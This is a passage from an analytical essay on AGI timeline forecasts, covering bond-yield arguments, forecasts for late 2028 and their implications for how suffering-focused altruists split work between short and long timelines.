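where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be very rich soon have little reason to save. Neither do people who expect to be dead, which works like a higher *ρ*. Either way, lenders demand a higher rate. Long-term real rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect such AI, whether safe or catastrophic, within the next thirty years.

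That argument works well against people who are nearly certain that AGI is coming, but much less well against a 10% chance in ten years. At worst, AGI makes a bond's payout worthless to its owner, so a 10% chance of AGI should take no more than 10% off the price of a ten-year bond. That raises the yield by at most 1.05 percentage points a year, compared with at most 0.15 points for a 1.5% chance. The effects of the two forecasts on the yield therefore differ by less than one point, while ten-year real yields in the United States rose by more than two points in 2022 as the central bank fought inflation. Nobody could have used bond yields in 2018 to tell a 10% chance from a 1.5% chance, so Baumann's "confidently" was too strong.

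Later evidence from bonds is mixed. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was about 1.2% when Baumann wrote and about 2.5% in 2025. If expectations of AGI explained the whole rise, that would imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within thirty years, but government borrowing and central banks also affect yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, whereas in this model growing belief in AGI should raise them.

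Share prices moved much more. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was worth about $140 billion in October 2018 and over $5 trillion seven years later. Investors in 2018 had not priced in even the commercial success of AI, which supports the commenters who thought markets don't look that far ahead. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has grown tenfold a year for several years. But investors can profit from AI that automates a lot of office work without ever becoming AGI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also pointed out that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from pilot projects and from computing deals financed by the sellers, so it could keep growing even if AI's abilities didn't improve. Investors no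 longer dismiss powerful AI, but we can't tell from share prices whether AGI is two years away or fifteen.

### Current forecasts for late 2028

The people closest to the technology give some of the shortest forecasts. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives the date as 2028 or possibly 2029.

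Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier, and their latest update, from August, moved them slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment on the August post, Kokotajlo's median is November 2028, and he gives a 23% chance of such AI by the end of 2027. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later.

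The group first forecasts an earlier milestone, when AI is so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already speeds up these engineers by a factor of 2, that the factor minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a factor of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting point. A study by METR, which tests AI systems, found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 delays the milestone by a year. The AI Futures Project also extrapolated revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, and got similar dates. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than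 agreement between independent estimates would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

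The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus falls in between. Its main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, the median forecast was February 2033 as of September 4, 2026.

The table below converts these into rough probabilities for late October 2028, Baumann's deadline. In each range, the higher figure assumes a constant yearly chance, and the lower one assumes a chance that rises steadily from zero.

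| Forecaster | Kind of AI | Forecast | By late October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical human cognitive abilities | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | over 50%, provisionally at least 65% |
| Kokotajlo | Top expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median November 2028 | just under 50% |
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Two to three years from October 2026 | no probability given |
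| Metaculus | One system passing four tests, including a physical one | Median February 2033 | 7-21% |
| Ord | Able to take over the world and doubling scientific progress | Median 2038 | just under 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Better than strong professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 | 1-4% |

Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. Legg's threshold is probably the easiest to reach, while Ord's requires AI to have already changed the world, and the panel's requires most of its members to agree that AGI exists. But Kokotajlo's threshold is at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects, and his median is still more than twenty years earlier.

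Recent experience counts somewhat against the panel. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The panel's own short-term forecasts show the same problem. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasters who overshot, and argues that as a group they shouldn't change their views much as a result. Someone can also be wrong about the next benchmark without being wrong about AGI, since people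 can agree on the benchmarks and disagree about how much they matter.

Of the forecasts that can be turned into probabilities, only the panel's is compatible with a 1-2% chance of AGI by late 2028. Even the panel assigns that probability to about two and a half years, whereas Baumann assigned it to ten. Ord thinks AI will more likely than not take over a decade to transform the world, but he gives it a nearly 10% chance of doing so within the same two and a half years. None of these forecasts uses Baumann's economic definition, which also counts physical work and so should make the probability for 2028 far lower.

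## What would long or short timelines mean for reducing suffering risks?

In *Thoughts on short timelines*, Baumann draws no conclusions about s-risks or what anyone should work on. This section therefore draws the implications from his other writing and from the work of other researchers who share his aim of reducing suffering.

### Why timing affects the choice of work

Baumann connects timelines to reducing suffering risks most directly in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a 2017 post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. He asks whether altruists should shape AI through technical research or by other means, such as policy, international cooperation and spreading altruistic values. The technical research he has in mind is mainly work on the control problem, the problem of making superintelligent AI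 act in accordance with human values.

Timelines matter here mostly because they affect how much safety work other people will do. If AGI comes soon, it will surprise most people and few will have worked on safety, so each additional researcher can make a large difference. A hard takeoff strengthens the case for technical work, because people might lose influence over AI too quickly for policy or persuasion to help. If AGI is far off, industry will use AI widely before then, and costly failures will lead customers and regulators to demand safer systems. Companies and governments would then spend far more on safety than effective altruists could, so altruists might achieve more through policy or by spreading concern for all sentient beings. Technical researchers also need a fairly clear picture of what advanced AI will look like, which is harder to get when it is decades away.

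Baumann adds that other people's safety work makes his own less necessary only if they work on the same problems. This caveat matters a lot for s-risks, because a company has commercial reasons to build AI that does what its customers want, but much weaker reasons to study how a conflict between powerful AI systems could cause suffering on a vast scale. Such work could stay neglected even on a long timeline. Baumann says this may lead to "slightly different strategic conclusions", which seems too weak, because if hardly anyone else will do technical work on s-risks, long timelines give altruists little reason to leave it to others.

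Baumann leaned toward long timelines, a soft takeoff and AI spread across the economy instead of concentrated in one system. Because many experts disagreed, he was only mildly skeptical of technical work on the control problem. He wanted effective altruists to pursue several approaches at once, and thought gaining expertise and credibility among AI researchers would be useful on any timeline.

### The case for patience

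Baumann's later work assumes there is time to prepare. In *Thoughts on patient philanthropy* (2020), he considered whether altruists should invest their money now and spend it later. He thought this might especially suit people focused on suffering, because they can usually do more about a risk in the years shortly before it materializes, and serious s-risks probably require technology that is still far off. He knew of few urgent ways to reduce s-risks directly, so he favored investing money, as well as building a movement and researching priorities. But good opportunities may become scarcer over time, and investors have to accept risk to earn a decent return.

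Short timelines weaken the case for saving money to spend later, since money still invested when AGI arrives may come too late to help. Suppose AGI would make unspent savings useless to altruists and has the same chance of arriving each year. A 1.5% chance of AGI within ten years would then reduce the expected value of invested money by about 0.15% a year. A 10% chance would reduce it by about 1% a year, and a 50% chance by 6.7%, roughly the long-run return on US stocks after inflation. Waiting can therefore still make sense if the chance of AGI within ten years is 10%, but it would be hard to defend at 50%.

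The work of Baumann's organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering, also depends on having time. In *AMA* (2020), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, he said it mainly aimed to start a wider research project on how best to reduce suffering, by producing research and persuading others to share its concerns. Asked what great success would look like in ten years, he said that many more thoughtful people would care about s-risks and that research on these risks would have taken hold in academia or other social movements. In the longer run, he hoped for a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. His example of a compromise was cultivated meat, which could reduce animal suffering while still giving meat eaters what they want.

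If AGI arrived in 2028, it would come before the end of those ten years. Some of the work would still be useful, because people who already understood s-risks could advise AI companies or governments. But a change in society's values would probably come too late to influence the first AGI systems. Baumann also acknowledged the opposite danger, that s-risks might be too far in the future for anyone to do much about them yet. He didn't believe this, but said it might eventually lead him to conclude that s-risks should not be a top priority.

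### What changes between 1-2% and 10%?

Readers of the EA Forum copy of *Thoughts on short timelines* wondered whether Baumann's disagreement had any practical consequences. One guessed that the people he was arguing with would consider even 1-2% non-negligible, given the stakes. Another warned that loud talk of AGI within ten years would damage the reputation of AI safety researchers if AGI didn't arrive by then. This commenter preferred to talk about the next 20 or 30 years, since making AI safe might take that long anyway. A third asked whether we would try to deflect an asteroid any differently if its chance of hitting Earth were 1% instead of 10%.

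The asteroid comparison leaves out the option of preparing for AGI that arrives later, when the stakes are also enormous. High stakes are therefore a reason to focus on short timelines only if more is at stake, or if altruists can do more about it, when AGI comes early.

Let *p* be the probability of a short timeline. Let *S* be the leverage of work that helps only on short timelines, meaning how much good a unit of that work does if the timeline is short. Let *L* be the leverage of work that helps only on longer ones. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when *pS* = (1 − *p*)*L*, so to match the other kind, short-timeline work needs (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much leverage, which equals the odds against a short timeline.

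However, much work is useful on both short and long timelines. Research on current AI systems might help a lot if AGI comes by 2028 and still help somewhat if it comes later. If such research is half as useful on longer timelines as work designed for them, it needs only half as much leverage on short timelines as work that helps only on short timelines.

| Chance of AGI within ten years | Leverage needed if the work is useless later | Leverage needed if it is half as useful later |
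|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 66 times | 33 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 4.5 times |
| 50% | equal | half |

A ninefold advantage is plausible for someone in an unusually good position, such as a researcher who could influence how a leading company trains its models. A 66-fold advantage is much harder to believe. Forecasts for late 2028 now range from about 1% to over 50%, so the leverage needed depends mostly on which forecaster one trusts.

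One reply on the forum pointed out that a 0.01% risk and a 90% risk deserve different amounts of effort, and that there is no special threshold between 1% and 10%. Suppose a movement has 100 people, each doubling of the number working on a problem does the same amount of good, and short and long timelines offer equal leverage. The best split then matches the probabilities, so one or two people should specialize in short timelines if the chance is 1.5%, and ten if it is 10%. If short timelines offer five times the leverage, the numbers rise to about 7 and 36. Choosing between Baumann's estimate and his opponents' would therefore change what a sizable part of the movement does, though neither estimate justifies abandoning short or long timelines.

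The commenter who had asked about the asteroid wanted to know what people would do differently. They knew of no public strategy for AGI within ten years, whatever its probability. That was a fair complaint in 2018, because work has high leverage only if someone can say what it is and why it would help.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate the difference by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that fewer people are preparing for short timelines and that AI is more likely to seize control from humanity in them, which are common arguments that short timelines offer more leverage. But they add that longer timelines give altruists time to gain resources and understanding. They estimate that the effective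 altruism community has grown by 10-25% a year. At that pace, it would have about two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The value of the work is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

They each estimated the second factor by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both thought that a small group could seize power more easily if AI developed very quickly, while long timelines made it more likely that authoritarian countries would control much of the future.

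By Taylor's figures, the same reduction in takeover risk is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. A researcher who could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore favor 2027 only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points that year. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could have that much more effect in 2027. They think donors should usually aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. People trying to improve futures without a takeover should probably focus on timelines longer than ten years, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on those timelines.

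These comparisons leave out how likely each timeline is. If short timelines have a 1.5% chance and every longer timeline resembles the 2035 case, someone would have to reduce takeover risk about 85 to 100 times as much on short timelines as on longer ones to justify working only on short timelines. At a 10% chance, the figure falls to about 12 to 14 times. MacAskill and Taylor admit that they might have ranked the timelines differently on another day, but such changes would matter little compared with the roughly 66-to-1 odds against short timelines at a 1.5% chance.

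The best reply is that work aimed at short timelines can be much more precise. Someone preparing for AGI within two years knows which companies and officials matter and what the AI systems are like, which someone preparing for 2045 has to guess. Short timelines are probably also riskier, so there is more risk to reduce. And people who prepare for early AGI can turn to longer-term work if it doesn't come, whereas those who wait too long can't make up the lost preparation. These are good reasons for people who already have the right skills and contacts to focus on short timelines if their probability is at least 10%. The reasons are weaker for donors and students, and at a probability of 1.5% the combined advantage would have to be enormous to justify that focus.

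People focused on s-risks can use this reasoning but not the estimates. MacAskill and Taylor estimate the chance of a nearly ideal future, whereas someone trying to prevent extreme suffering needs to know how much suffering each outcome would contain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, making AI follow human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. For example, people could deliberately use obedient AI to cause suffering, so preventing a takeover might not help as much as MacAskill and Taylor's formula suggests.

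Their point that AI safety researchers currently have close ties to the leading AI companies applies more directly. These ties make the companies more likely to take an unusual concern such as the suffering of digital minds seriously. The researchers' influence would probably decline if governments took over AI development or Chinese companies took the lead. Longer timelines would give people more time to spread concern for all sentient beings, but perhaps less access to those who build the AI.

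### The disagreement over AI's priority

Researchers who want to reduce suffering also disagree about how much to focus on AI. Lukas Gloor argued for prioritizing it in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, and Magnus Vinding answered him point by point in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Gloor argued that advanced AI might be better than people at preserving itself and its goals, so anyone who influenced those goals early could affect the future for a very long time. To show that AI might come fairly soon, he cited a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, whose median dates for human-level AI were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance.

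Vinding objected that people often use "intelligence" for two things, cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. Better thinking doesn't immediately produce more energy or faster machines, and many machines already reach 15-40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Vinding therefore doubted that AI could cause runaway growth. He also thought altruists hadn't considered carefully enough what else they could do with their time, and wanted more research into which problems to prioritize.

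In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding disputes the idea that fast scenarios deserve priority because more is at stake in them. He argues that a society could also lock in bad values gradually, and that altruists might be more likely to succeed, and less likely to do accidental harm, when change is slow. He favors flexible resources, such as money and a larger movement, along with better values and institutions. He doubts that rapid change is coming, partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth. But hardware trends turned out to be a poor guide once AI companies began spending much more.

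The dispute depends only partly on whether AGI arrives within ten years. Gloor thought AI would deserve serious concern even if it were a century away. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide calls work on AI "relatively urgent" on the basis of a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2059. Someone could accept Baumann's estimate that AGI by 2028 was only 1-2% likely and still share Gloor's priorities. Short timelines are a bigger problem for Vinding's position, because building a movement, improving institutions and developing wiser values all take years.

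Baumann is closer to Vinding, his co-founder, but he hasn't treated the Center on Long-Term Risk as a rival. He recommended donating to both organizations in *AMA*, and the Center's *Transparency* page listed him as a trustee in November 2025.

### What the two organizations are doing

The Center on Long-Term Risk now works closely with the people who develop and test AI. Its *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. The Center planned to build relationships with these groups, run language model experiments that outsiders could easily evaluate, and study when an intervention can be relied on to reduce s-risks. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems and asks for $400,000 to meet the Center's 2026 budget.

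By summer 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had two lines of research. One is experimental work on model personas, the characters and traits that language models take on. The other is theoretical work on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AI systems negotiate that leave no party worse off, however the negotiation turns out. For example, two systems might agree in advance to settle a conflict harmlessly, with the same winner as if they had fought. Research on personas could be useful quickly, since companies can apply the findings to models they are already building. The work on negotiation could matter on any timeline, but only if developers adopt it before their systems are powerful enough to make serious threats.

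The Center for Reducing Suffering still puts more emphasis on research, outreach and community building. In its *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, it sought $200,000 to expand this work in 2026; its yearly budget had historically been about $125,000. It announced a second round of its six-week introductory fellowship on s-risks, and the Center's Zoé Roy-Stang invited applications for a course on suffering-focused ethics from July 13 to August 23, 2026. Such courses could produce useful researchers within a year or two, but they make most sense if those researchers then have a decade or more to work. MacAskill and Taylor likewise think outreach to students is worth much less if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027.

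Together, the two organizations cover short and long timelines. Toby Ord recommended a similar combination for governments in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said they should guard against early AI while also building institutions and movements that may take many years. Ord warned that people shouldn't use uncertainty as an excuse to plan for whichever timeline is most convenient. That applies to people who like slow, careful research as much as to those who find emergencies motivating.

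### Has Baumann changed his mind?

Baumann doesn't appear to have published a new estimate of when AGI will arrive on his own site, where the newest English post listed in March 2026 was a 2020 essay on patient philanthropy. The abstract of *How can we reduce s-risks?* (2021) and the publisher's description of his 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, give no timeline. He also discussed transformative AI on a podcast, but the summary in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *A Misconception about Reducing Suffering* doesn't include a forecast.

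Baumann may have given a new estimate in the book or the podcast itself, so the lack of one here doesn't show that he still believes the old one. If his estimate has risen to 10%, he could still justify patient investment and slow movement-building, but he would have much more reason to support people who can influence AI companies now.
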